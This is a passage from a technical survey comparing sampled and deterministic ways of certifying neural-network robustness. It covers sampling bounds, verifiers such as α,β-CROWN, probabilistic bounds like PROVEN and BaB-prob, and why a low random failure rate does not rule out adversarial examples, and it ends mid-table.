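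The tester can also use fewer runs by testing more inputs. If at least 1% of inputs have a p of at least 1%, the average p is at least one in 10,000. The tester can rule this out at 95% confidence if the network makes no errors on 29,956 fresh inputs, each perturbed once. This takes about a seventh as many runs as testing 299 inputs with 688 perturbations each, but about a hundred times as many inputs. A network whose average p is close to one in 10,000 will also usually fail the test.

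This calculation requires a local check with a valid error level δ. A check that fits a normal curve to the class scores, as RoMA does, has no known δ.

### Averages by class and curves over thresholds

gRoMA applies RoMA to a sample of images from one class and averages the scores. Levy and colleagues tested a DenseNet with about 800,000 parameters, which took less than 21 minutes per class. The average robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. They conclude that there are significant gaps between the classes, but the largest gap is 0.39 percentage points and the error they allowed for each average was five points. The airplane images also all showed one type of aircraft, the Airbus A320-200, so their average describes that aircraft and not the class.

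The cat figure corresponds to an average failure probability of 0.48%, close to that of the toy networks above. With 100 images, it could mean 0.48% at every image, or 48% at one image and zero at the other 99. The average alone does not distinguish these cases, although gRoMA computes a score for each image before averaging.

Li and colleagues plot a cumulative robustness curve, which shows, for each threshold t, the share of inputs whose failure probability is at most t. A tester can read off the share for whatever threshold an application requires. Li and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten characters on inputs from a program that generates new characters, so they could sample as many new inputs as they needed.

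For very small thresholds, each local check needs multi-level splitting, which was too slow to run on every input. Li and colleagues therefore ran it on 60 characters. For each of another 740, they used 200 perturbations, fitted a normal distribution to the margin scores, and corrected the resulting estimate with a regression learned from the first 60. They estimated that p was at most 10⁻⁵ for 95.0% of characters, at most 10⁻¹⁰ for 86.4%, and at most 10⁻¹⁵ for 73.5%.

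They call all the methods they compared unbiased and rank them by how little the results vary between repetitions. At 10⁻¹⁵, it is doubtful that the methods are all unbiased. Splitting alone, on about 70 characters per repetition, averaged 76.4%, and a difference of 2.9 points over 30 repetitions is about three times what chance would typically produce. The reference is also questionable, because its splitting runs used ten random moves per level on images of 784 pixels, whereas Webb and colleagues had needed hundreds. Too few moves make a network look safer than it is. The curve is a good way to report results, but the far left of this one is a rough estimate with no confidence level.

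### Random inputs, worst-case perturbations

The check at each input can also be for adversarial robustness, in which case the only probability is over inputs. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use a verifier to find how far each correctly classified image can change in any direction before an adversarial example appears. These distances form the network's robustness distribution. Its 5% quantile, which they call the robustness margin for a permitted error of 5%, is the radius within which 95% of the images have no adversarial example.

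One of their two estimators uses only the order of the distances. By the same arithmetic as above, the smallest distance among 59 images is a lower bound on the 5% quantile at 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With 20 images, there is a 36% chance that none lies below the quantile, and Kielhöfer and colleagues found this estimator ineffective with fewer than 20. The other estimator assumes that the distances follow a log-normal distribution. It needed about 100 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, compared with at least 200 for the first. Using fewer images is worthwhile when each one requires a verifier, but the estimate depends on the log-normal distribution fitting the lower tail, where there are the fewest data.

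Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, add the softmax score, on the reasoning that a system can decline to answer when the score is low. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw n inputs independently from the population.
2. For each, record the softmax score of the predicted label, and obtain the distance to the nearest adversarial example from a "local robustness oracle", which can be any method that measures or bounds this distance.
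3. For any score κ, take the smallest distance among the sampled inputs that score at least κ. This is the radius that the method certifies for future inputs with that score.

The proof uses an ε-net, a tool from computational geometry. (The ε in the name is a probability, written γ here because ε already denotes a radius.) Each input is a point in a plane, with its distance on one axis and its score on the other. The counterexamples to a claim about radius ε and score κ are the points in the corner where the distance is below ε and the score is at least κ. A sample is a net if it has at least one point in every corner whose probability is γ or more. So if a net has no points in a corner, the probability of that corner must be below γ.

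How many inputs make a net depends on how flexible the corners are. The usual measure of this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points from which some corner can pick out every possible subset. For corners it is 2. Suitably placed, two points can be separated in all four ways, but three never can, because any corner that contains both the point with the largest distance and the point with the lowest score must contain the third as well. The number of pixels, classes and weights has no effect, because the method has already reduced each input to two numbers. With a VC dimension of 2, n inputs form a net with probability at least 1 − δ if

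n ≥ (2 / (γ ln 2)) × [ ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2n) − ln(1 − e^(−nγ/8)) ].

In the main setting, γ is 0.0001 and δ is 0.5%, which requires a sample of 989,534 inputs. Another 0.5% allows for error in estimating how common high scores are, leaving 99% confidence overall. At that confidence, the following holds simultaneously for every radius ε and every score threshold κ that at least 1% of inputs reach: if no sampled input scoring at least κ has an adversarial example within ε, then fewer than 1% of future inputs scoring at least κ have one. This upper bound of 1% is γ divided by 0.01, the minimum share of inputs that must reach κ.

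Covering every score at once requires nearly a million inputs. Under the zero-failure rule, a tester who picks a single κ in advance needs only about 53,000 at the same γ and δ. For a grid of 100 values of κ, the union bound raises this to about 99,000.

The meaning of the guarantee depends on the oracle. Blohm and colleagues used a verifier, auto_LiRPA, that computes a distance within which no adversarial example can exist. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example may be larger, so the guarantee is valid but conservative. They also used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradients towards a change of label and reports the closest adversarial example it finds. A closer one may exist, so with PGD the guarantee covers only what this attack would find on future inputs.

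Blohm and colleagues ran the method 230 times on 40 networks, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and checked the certified radii on 10,000 test images. The largest network had over nine million parameters, and each run on it with PGD took up to five hours. In 211 runs the test images were consistent with the guarantee, and the other 19 runs violated it. They attribute most of the violations to a few unrepresentative splits of the data. Without those splits, there were 5 violations in 180 runs, or 2.8%, still above the allowed 1%.

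Nobody has a million unseen CIFAR-10 images, so instead of drawing new inputs from the population, Blohm and colleagues made about a hundred copies of each validation image with added Gaussian noise. They prove a version of the theorem for sampling from a distribution that differs from the real one. If no event's probability differs by more than Λ between the two, the 1% becomes (γ + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ), which is 12% at Λ = 0.1% and exceeds 100% at Λ = 0.5%. Noisy copies of a fixed set of images surely differ from new photographs by more than that. The theorem therefore does not cover the 211 consistent runs, though they are good empirical evidence that the method works.

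### Certificates with a marginal guarantee

Some systems must decide about each input as it arrives and cannot run the network thousands of times to do so. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and can prove that the majority label is stable up to some radius. The paper's method replaces the proof with a proxy. It runs the network on one noisy copy of the input and approves the input if the label's score is above a cut-off.

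They set the cut-off with 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs. The full certificate runs on each of them, and only those it cannot certify can become false approvals. The method then chooses the lowest cut-off for which

(1 + number of inputs the proxy approves without a full certificate) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − ε/σ),

where α is the permitted rate of false approvals and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The right-hand side is stricter than α because an adversary may have altered the future input by up to ε in the L2 norm. With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, it is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.41% at 0.5. At 0.75 it is only 0.083%. The left-hand side can never be less than 1/(n + 1), so a radius of 0.75 takes more than 1,200 calibration inputs, which would explain why they have no results for this version there. A version that does more sampling during calibration did reach it.

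On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, randomized smoothing certified 70.1% of images with 2,000 runs per image. The proxy approved 56.1% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the full certificate on the images the proxy rejected raised approval to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image. The extra 2.3 points over randomized smoothing come from images that the proxy approved without a full certificate.

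The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs. The 5% limit applies to the share of all inputs that are both approved and altered so that the label changes, not to the share of approvals that are wrong. At a radius of 0.5 the proxy approved only 29% of images, so a false-approval rate of 5% would have meant that one approval in six was wrong (the measured rate was 0.26%). Zargarbashi and colleagues also warn that the risk can exceed 5% in rare classes, and that it can do so with an unlucky calibration set because the guarantee averages over calibration sets too. They suggest using the proxy for tasks that tolerate a bounded error, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

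### From the sample to the system in use

All of these claims concern the population that the tester sampled. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile, and a global certificate applies to the deployed system only as far as the sampled population matches that profile. If network B's fragile inputs are photographs taken at dusk, and these make up 1% of the test images but 5% of the images in use, the average failure probability rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, although neither the network nor the noise has changed. A certified share is easier to adjust. If no event's probability differs by more than two percentage points between test and use, a certified share of 99% falls to 97%.

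Even a correct profile yields only a figure for the network. Zhao argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and describes what it would take to get from one to the other:

1. Choose a reliability measure for the system. For one that runs continuously, such as flight control, this is usually failures per hour. For one that acts on request, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, it is the probability of failure per demand.
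2. Set an acceptable level, with the help of safety standards for the field.
3. Model how the network interacts with the other software and hardware, including any backups, and express the system's reliability in terms of the network's local and global robustness.
4. Match the settings of the robustness test to the system. The distributions of inputs and perturbations should follow the operational profile, and what counts as an adversarial example should correspond to a failure of the system.
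5. Carry the statistical uncertainty of each estimate through to the final figure.

The difference between an average and a share matters most in the third step. Suppose a car brakes wrongly only if its network misreads the same object in three successive frames, each with independent noise. For network A, the probability is 0.005³, or about one in eight million per object. For network B, it is 0.01 × 0.5³, or one in 800. Both networks have the same average failure probability, but the system using network B fails 10,000 times as often. Zhao considers a rigorous method for these steps an open problem and notes that the field still lacks end-to-end case studies.

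Standards offer little numerical guidance. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021) sorts methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. It lists four requirements for statistical methods: suitable test data, a chosen model configuration, suitable metrics, and a statistical test of whether the model is robust enough. It also warns that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough "to provide any guarantees on system performance". This is too pessimistic about random sampling, which does give a guarantee for the distribution sampled, but it is fair about inputs outside that distribution.

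Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a full standard on formal methods. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC circulated it for comment as a draft dated December 2025 and still listed it as under development in June 2026. A finished standard could settle which bounds and sample sizes to use, but it is harder to standardise how to judge whether the test data resemble the inputs in use. ISO/IEC concedes in Part 1 that no general method exists for this and that the answer often depends on human judgement.

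## Comparison with certification from the network's weights

A sampled certificate can be wrong by chance, and it always allows a small share of failures. Deterministic certification has neither limitation. It uses a program called a verifier, which tries to prove from the network's weights that the perturbation set contains no adversarial example. This requires access to the weights, and the verifier often runs out of time or memory before it reaches an answer.

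### Exact search and bound propagation

A verifier is sound if every network it certifies as robust is robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it also certifies every robust network. The fastest verifiers are sound but incomplete.

Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with zero if it is negative. If we fix the sign of every neuron's sum, the network becomes a linear function, and standard software can find the highest margin score s exactly. Exact search works through these combinations of signs and tries to discard many at a time. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron whose sign can vary within the perturbation set, and the general problem is NP-hard.

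Bound propagation avoids the search. It computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, that is guaranteed to contain all the values the neuron can take. If the resulting upper limit on s is below 0, no perturbation changes the label. A network with two neurons shows how this works. Let u and v be the changes to two pixels, each between −1 and 1, and let

a = 2u + v, b = u + 2v, s = max(0, a) − max(0, b) − 2.

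The original input has u = v = 0 and a margin score of −2. Interval propagation, the simplest method, bounds both a and b between −3 and 3, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 3, and s is at most 3 − 0 − 2 = 1. Because this bound is positive, it does not prove robustness. The bound is too high because it combines the first neuron's largest output with the second's smallest, but the first neuron reaches 3 only at u = v = 1, where the second also outputs 3.

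Linear bounds keep track of this connection. Between −3 and 3, max(0, a) is never above the line a/2 + 3/2, and max(0, b) is never below the line b/4. Substituting both gives

s ≤ a/2 + 3/2 − b/4 − 2 = ¾u − ½.

The highest value is now ¼, which is closer but still above 0. The verifier can then split the problem on the sign of a. If a is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and s is at most −2. If a is positive, the first neuron outputs exactly a, and with b/2 as the lower line for the second neuron, s ≤ 1.5u − 2, which is at most −½. Both cases are below 0, so the network is robust. (The bound is also exact, since s reaches −½ at u = 1, v = −½.)

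Splitting in this way is called branch and bound. It makes bound propagation complete for ReLU networks, although the number of branches can grow exponentially. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these steps. It extends CROWN, an earlier program that computes linear bounds. The α refers to adjusting slopes such as the ¼ above to make the bound as tight as possible, and the β refers to including the splits in the linear bounds.

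### What a proof implies about p

If s is below 0 everywhere in the perturbation set, then p = 0 for every distribution confined to that set. The main advantage over a sampled certificate is that the engineer does not need to know how the noise is distributed, only that it stays within the set. Gaussian noise at the cap that Weng and colleagues used for digit images stays inside the L∞ ball in only about 12% of draws, so a proof for the ball alone would show only that p is at most about 88%.

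The converse holds except for exact ties, where s = 0. If p is exactly zero under a distribution that gives every open region of the set positive probability, no perturbation can have s above 0, because, as Huang and colleagues showed, a neighbourhood of failures would surround it. A tie can still occur. If the constant in the two-neuron network were 1.5 instead of 2, s would reach 0 at the single point u = 1, v = −½. A verifier would correctly report a violation there, but p under uniform noise would still be zero.

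No finite sample can establish that p is exactly zero. After a billion samples without a failure, the upper bound on p at δ = 0.001 is still about 7 in a billion, and a failing region of that size contains infinitely many adversarial examples.

### Sampling and verification on the same networks

Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO, their sequential test, with ERAN, which appeared above as an exact verifier for small aircraft networks but also offers faster, incomplete analyses. They used 33 networks for MNIST digits, with about 3,000 to 88,500 hidden neurons, and eleven L∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.25. At radii above 0.05, ERAN was inconclusive on more than half of the images. PROVERO finished every case within its ten-minute limit and gave a "Yes" or "No" in more than 95% of them. On five ImageNet networks with about 15 to 50 million hidden neurons, ERAN always timed out, while PROVERO finished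 within 2,000 seconds.

These results show that sampling scales better, but the two tools check different properties. ERAN tries to prove that there are no adversarial examples, whereas PROVERO's "Yes" in this experiment ruled out only a p above 0.11%. Many of the inconclusive images at a radius of 0.25 probably have adversarial examples. A sound verifier cannot certify such an image, but PROVERO can correctly answer "Yes" for it. The comparison does not separate these images from the ones where ERAN's bounds were too loose.

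The choice of analysis also put ERAN at a disadvantage. Baluta and colleagues used its DeepZono analysis because another, DeepPoly, ran out of memory on their machine, and they left out two slower, more precise ones. As a sanity check, they report that PROVERO answered "Yes" wherever ERAN did. This must happen if both programs work correctly, because when ERAN's proof is right, p is zero, no sample can fail, and PROVERO always returns "Yes".

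In a comparison by Webb and colleagues, the two methods complement each other. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST in the ordinary way, then for another 100 passes through the data with a method by Wong and Kolter that makes networks easier to certify. That method computes a convex region containing every output that perturbations can produce, and certifies an image if the whole region has the right label. At several points during training, Webb and colleagues counted how many of 50 test images it certified at a radius of 0.1, and how many had an estimated failure probability of zero under their own splitting method.

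Wong and Kolter's method is sound but can fail to certify robust images, so the share of images it certifies is a lower bound on the share that are robust. The share for which splitting gives an estimate of zero is an upper bound, because a positive estimate always comes from a real adversarial example. Splitting can miss adversarial examples, which makes this bound looser. Any search for adversarial examples would also give an upper bound, and an attack that follows the gradients would often give a tighter one.

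Splitting also gave results where the proof method could not run. Wong and Kolter's method needs memory for every neuron whose sign can change under perturbation. Even on this small network, there were too many of these for the graphics processor before the 32nd pass, and at radii of 0.2 and 0.3 the method ran out of memory throughout. The extra training aimed at a radius of 0.1. Splitting showed that it improved robustness at 0.2 but began to reduce it at 0.3 after about 20 passes, which a yes/no certificate at 0.1 could not have revealed.

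### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Both comparisons used verifiers from 2018 and 2019, and verifiers have since improved. They now compete annually, and the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

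The 2026 benchmarks range from ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks with five inputs and 300 neurons, to a vision transformer and a version of VGG16. VGG16, with about 15 million hidden neurons, is the smallest of the five ImageNet architectures on which ERAN timed out. α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark. Each benchmark's proposer chooses the radius and the time limit, so a network's inclusion does not mean that anyone can certify it at a useful radius.

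Success rates on mid-sized networks give a better idea of what is practical. In a 2025 test, α,β-CROWN settled 70 of 72 cases within five minutes each for a CIFAR-10 network with 45,000 neurons. These cases involved smooth brightness changes across the image, controlled by only 16 parameters. It settled 18 of 24 cases within 200 seconds each for a residual network with 17 convolutional layers on Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs.

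A deterministic "yes" can also be wrong in practice, because the proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another "violated" it with an input slightly outside the allowed set, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the set, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only if a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample does not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the software rounds.

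The scoring does not rule out statistical answers either. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool gains on average from any answer with more than a 93.75% chance of being right. NNV, which came fifth in both years, had a mode based on conformal prediction in 2025, a sampling method that Kaulen and colleagues note gives only probabilistic guarantees. The right answer is usually not known in advance, so the organisers treat a "yes" as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rare failures are the hardest to find, so a mistaken statistical "yes" would often go unnoticed.

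### Provable bounds on p

A third family of methods uses the weights to bound p itself. PROVEN, by Weng and colleagues, starts from the same linear bounds as CROWN. For the two-neuron network, the first linear bound was s ≤ ¾u − ½, which is not enough for a proof because it can reach ¼. But the bound is 0 or more only when u is at least ⅔. If u is uniform between −1 and 1, this has a probability of 1/6, so p is at most 16.7%, which is a loose bound because the true p is zero.

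With many inputs, PROVEN can use Hoeffding's inequality, here applied to the pixels of a single perturbation instead of to repeated trials. Suppose the linear bound is s ≤ Σ wᵢnᵢ − t, where nᵢ is the noise in pixel i. If the noise has mean zero, lies between −ε and ε and is independent from pixel to pixel, then

p ≤ exp(−t² / (2ε² Σ wᵢ²)).

A worst-case proof requires every pixel to be unable to push s to 0 even when all of them push together, so it needs ε Σ |wᵢ| < t. Independent noise rarely pushes in one direction at once. For 784 pixels with equal weights, the formula guarantees a p of at most 1% at a radius about nine times the largest one a worst-case proof allows. (With only one or two inputs there is little to cancel out. On the two-neuron network, the formula gives 80%, much worse than the 16.7% from the exact calculation.)

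The gains on trained networks are far smaller than ninefold. On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, PROVEN's average radius for a p of at most 1% was 0.0556, compared with 0.0357 for CROWN's worst-case certificate. On two larger CIFAR-10 networks, PROVEN's advantage was 5% and 9%. The gains are probably small because the linear bound must hold throughout the perturbation set. As the radius grows, more neurons can change sign, the lines fit them less well, and t shrinks. The formula also requires independent noise, so it doesn't apply when a whole image gets darker at once, because the pixels then change together.

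NPAQ, an earlier tool by Baluta and colleagues, uses model counting. It translates the network and the property into a logical formula and counts the inputs that satisfy it. If an image has 784 black-or-white pixels and up to five may flip, there are about 2.45 trillion variants, and p under a uniform distribution is the number of failing variants divided by this total. NPAQ's count is approximate but guaranteed, at a chosen confidence, to be within a chosen factor of the true count, which is useful when p is small. But NPAQ works only on binarized networks, whose weights and activations take two values, and Baluta and colleagues put its limit at around 50,000 parameters. It could not handle any of the 38 networks on which they tested PROVERO.

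### Splitting the inputs

Branch and bound can tighten a bound on p just as it tightens a worst-case bound. A method by Boetius, Leue and Sutter divides the space of inputs into boxes and applies bound propagation to each one. This proves some boxes entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and leaves the rest undecided. The probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on p, and the probability of the unsafe and undecided boxes together is an upper bound. The method then splits the undecided boxes further.

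The difficulty is the number of boxes, since halving every side of a box with d inputs produces 2ᵈ smaller ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, try to place the cuts better. A "probabilistic hull" is a box aligned with the noise distribution, so that its probability under Gaussian noise is easy to calculate. Their method repeats four steps:

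1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on random points inside it, and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.
3. Fit a regression tree to these points. The tree cuts the box into smaller boxes that roughly follow the boundary.
4. Use CROWN to check each new box, and label it safe, unsafe or undecided.

The samples only suggest where to cut. CROWN has to prove the label of every box, so an unlucky sample makes the method slower and does not make its answer wrong. (Li, Chen and colleagues describe the network as a black box, which is true of the sampling step, but CROWN needs the weights.)

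On nine ACAS Xu networks, the method took between 47 and 386 seconds and produced intervals for p that were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide. ProbStar, a tool that works only for ReLU networks, gave wider intervals each time and was usually slower. Plain branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, did not finish on any of the nine within two hours.

These intervals are certain to contain p, apart from rounding errors, but they are too wide to be informative about small failure probabilities. For one network, p is between 0.01% and 7.6%. The method stopped once no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵, so at least 7,600 boxes remained undecided. A million random samples would estimate p to within 0.2 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, and a network this small can process them in seconds. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons, the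 intervals were between 8 and 65 percentage points wide. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs.

Sampling can also replace the proof of each box. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) argues that provable methods can't scale because the problem is #P-hard, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The method uses an ensemble of random decision trees to propose regions that have a desired output, then gives statistical guarantees on how pure the regions are and how much they cover.

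### Splitting the neurons

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the signs of neurons instead, as α,β-CROWN does. The number of inputs then matters less. The two-neuron network again shows the steps if we lower its constant from 2 to 1, so that

s = max(0, a) − max(0, b) − 1.

This network fails on a triangle that makes up 1/24 of the square of allowed perturbations, so p under uniform noise is 4.2%. Without splits, the linear bound is s ≤ ¾u + ½, which gives an upper bound on p of 5/6. After a split on the sign of a, no failure is possible when a is negative, and the bound for the other branch falls to 1/6. After another split on the sign of b, the network is linear in every branch, and adding the branches' contributions to p gives exactly 1/24. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the bound is always exact for ReLU networks once every neuron's sign is fixed, so the method is complete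 as well as sound.

Each method had two minutes per image to determine whether at least 95% of Gaussian perturbations leave the label unchanged. The table shows the share of cases that each method settled. "Input splitting" is the method of Boetius, Leue and Sutter. The BaB-prob figures are for the better of its two rules for choosing the next neuron.

| Network | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob |
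|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% |

PROVEN took less than a tenth of a second per image on these networks, while BaB-prob averaged 65 seconds on the second network and 85 on the third. Input splitting was clearly better on ACAS Xu, where there are few inputs to split. Li, Chen and colleagues report two-hour timeouts for plain branch and bound on the same family of networks, but their task was harder than the one on which input splitting reached 92%. Their experiment kept splitting until every undecided box was tiny, whereas a threshold test can stop as soon as both bounds on p are on the same side of 5%.

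BaB-prob's answers are certain if the probability of each branch is calculated exactly. This calculation is slow when the noise has many dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities by random sampling and report a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ for nearly all their certificates. With these estimates, BaB-prob offers nothing that sampling cannot, because its "yes" is the same kind of claim as a plain sampled certificate. The zero-failure rule can certify a p below 5% at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁴ after only 180 runs of the network without a failure, in well under a second and without access to the weights.

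### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

PT-LiRPA instead adds sampling to a verifier to make it faster. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli present it in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. Ordinary linear bounds are loose because the range computed for each neuron is wider than necessary, and these errors build up from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA runs the network on random perturbations, records the lowest and highest value at each neuron, and uses these narrower ranges to compute the linear bounds.

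Their worked example uses a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The true output lies between −33.0 and about 18.9. Interval propagation gives bounds of −56 to 32, and CROWN gives −42 to 24.3. CROWN with ranges estimated from 10,000 samples gives −34.4 to 24.2, which brings the lower bound much closer to the true minimum.

However, a sampled range can never be wider than the true one, so the lines may fail for perturbations that the sample missed, and the result is no longer a proof. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli offer two guarantees instead.

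The first covers only a chosen share of the perturbation set. For example, with 99% confidence, the final bound holds for at least 99% of uniformly drawn perturbations. For a certified network, this means the failure probability p is at most 1%, which the zero-failure rule can establish with 459 runs without a failure. For a network with 1,024 neurons, the PT-LiRPA theorem requires about 1.2 billion samples for the same claim, because it needs a separate, very accurate range for every neuron.

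The second guarantee covers the whole set. It widens each sampled range by a correction from extreme value theory, which uses the gaps between the lowest samples to estimate how far below them the true minimum lies. The correction requires the lowest values to follow a particular limiting distribution, and it is only approximate for a finite sample. In the small example, the corrected output range, −34.02 to 18.83, still ended just below the true maximum. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli therefore use the corrected ranges only to draw the lines and use the verifier for the final bound.

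High-dimensional inputs make the problem much worse. If a first-layer neuron gives all 784 pixels of an MNIST image the same weight w, apart from the sign, its sum can change by up to 784wε. Under uniform noise, the standard deviation of this change is only about 16wε, and the largest change among 350,000 samples is about 75wε, less than a tenth of the true maximum. A verifier can compute this range exactly in the first layer, but random samples are also unlikely to get near the extremes in later layers. In the published test with 350,000 samples, the corrections averaged about 8% of the lowest sampled value, too little to close such a gap.

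That test also allowed each correction a 1% chance of being too small. The confidence for the whole network is 1 − 2mp′, where m is the number of neurons and p′ is the chance of error for each correction. With 1,024 neurons and p′ = 1%, this is far below zero and guarantees nothing. An overall confidence of 99% requires a p′ of about 5 in a million, which would make the corrections roughly 2,000 times larger by the published formula. Ranges that wide would be useless, so it is hard to see how the certificates can have the reported 99% confidence.

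The bounds may still be right in many cases. On one MNIST network, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli compared them with an exact calculation for a single image, and all ten output ranges contained the true ranges. The final step takes the worst case over all inputs, so a sampled range causes harm only if it is wrong for a neuron that affects the result. The method also runs an attack first, which finds the easy failures.

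In the 2025 test described above, PT-LiRPA decided all 72 brightness cases in 409 seconds, compared with 1,554 for α,β-CROWN, and all 24 Tiny ImageNet cases in 426 seconds, compared with 1,430. It returned "safe" for all eight cases that ordinary α,β-CROWN had failed to decide. Nothing confirms these eight verdicts in the way that a counterexample would confirm an "unsafe" one.

The paper also reports that PT-LiRPA certifies radii up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's, with at least 99% confidence for both. But the two radii have different meanings. Within PROVEN's radius, at least 99% of perturbations leave the label unchanged, whereas within PT-LiRPA's, the claimed probability that no perturbation changes the label is at least 99%.

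### Access, guarantees and scale

| Method | Access needed | What it guarantees | What can be wrong | Scale in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, such as PROVERO | Outputs only | p is below a threshold, with confidence 1 − δ | An unlucky sample, or the wrong noise distribution | ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden neurons |
| α,β-CROWN | Weights | No adversarial example in the set | Rounding errors; the tool may give no answer | 45,000 neurons, 70 of 72 cases settled |
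| PROVEN | Weights and a noise model | An upper bound on p | Noise that is not independent; the bound may be too loose to use | 10 layers of 1,024 neurons, 7% of cases settled |
| NPAQ | Weights | The number of failing inputs to within a chosen factor, with a chosen confidence | An unlucky run of the randomized count | Binarized networks with about 50,000 parameters |
| Probabilistic hulls | Weights and a Gaussian noise model | An interval that contains p | Rounding errors; the interval may be very wide | 5 inputs and 300 neurons in 47 to 386 seconds |
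| BaB-prob | Weights and a noise model | p is above or below a threshold | Sampling errors in the branch probabilities | 10 layers of 1,024 neurons, 57% of cases settled |
| PT-LiRPA | Weights | No adversarial example, if the corrected ranges hold | Sampled ranges that are too narrow | 45,000 neurons, all 72 cases settled |

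## Why a low failure probability does not rule out an adversarial example

Sampling works on networks that are much too large for a verifier, so it is tempting to treat a sampled bound on p as evidence about attackers as well. The argument goes like this:

1. A random perturbation from the allowed set almost never changes the label.
2. An attacker has to choose a perturbation from the same set.
3. Therefore an attacker will almost never change the label.

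A low failure probability means that a perturbation drawn at random from the tester's distribution is unlikely to cause a misclassification. An attacker can instead use class scores or gradients to search for a perturbation that works, and needs only one. How rarely such perturbations turn up in random samples has little bearing on how hard they are to find by searching.

### A linear classifier that noise never fools

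Consider a two-class classifier for images the size of CIFAR-10's, whose margin score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 input values. All the weights have the same size and their L2 norm is 1, so each is 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018 or its negative. If the original image has a margin score of −t, a perturbation n changes it to

s = Σ wᵢnᵢ − t.

With an L∞ radius of ε, the strongest attack raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every other value by ε. Each of the 3,072 changes adds 0.018ε to the score, for a total of 55.4ε. Let t be half of this, 27.7ε. An attacker can then change the label by shifting every value by ε/2 in the same directions.

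For uniform noise with the same radius, Hoeffding's inequality (in the form that PROVEN uses) gives

p ≤ exp(−t² / (2ε² Σ wᵢ²)) = exp(−768/2) = e⁻³⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁷.

A sharper bound for uniform noise puts p even lower, below 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. Running the classifier a million times per second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10²³ samples, far too few to expect a failure. Multi-level splitting would also miss the failure if it used the floor of e⁻²⁵⁰ that Webb and colleagues set in one of their experiments. If it kept a tenth of the samples at each level, it would reach the floor after 109 levels and return an estimate of zero, but reaching the failure would take more than 400 further levels.

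The attack works because all 3,072 of its changes push the score in the same direction. A typical uniform sample has a larger L2 length than the attack (32ε compared with 27.7ε), but the effects of its changes on the score mostly cancel out. Their total has a standard deviation of only 0.58ε, so the change needed is 48 standard deviations away.

An attacker who knows the weights can get that direction directly from their signs. One who sees only the class scores can find it in 3,073 runs of the classifier, first on the original image and then with each input value raised in turn to see whether the margin score goes up or down. The probability that any of 3,073 random tries would succeed is below 10⁻⁵⁴¹.

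The table shows how p depends on the attacker's task when t varies and everything else stays the same.

| Share of the radius ε that an attacker needs | Failure probability p under uniform noise |
|---|---|
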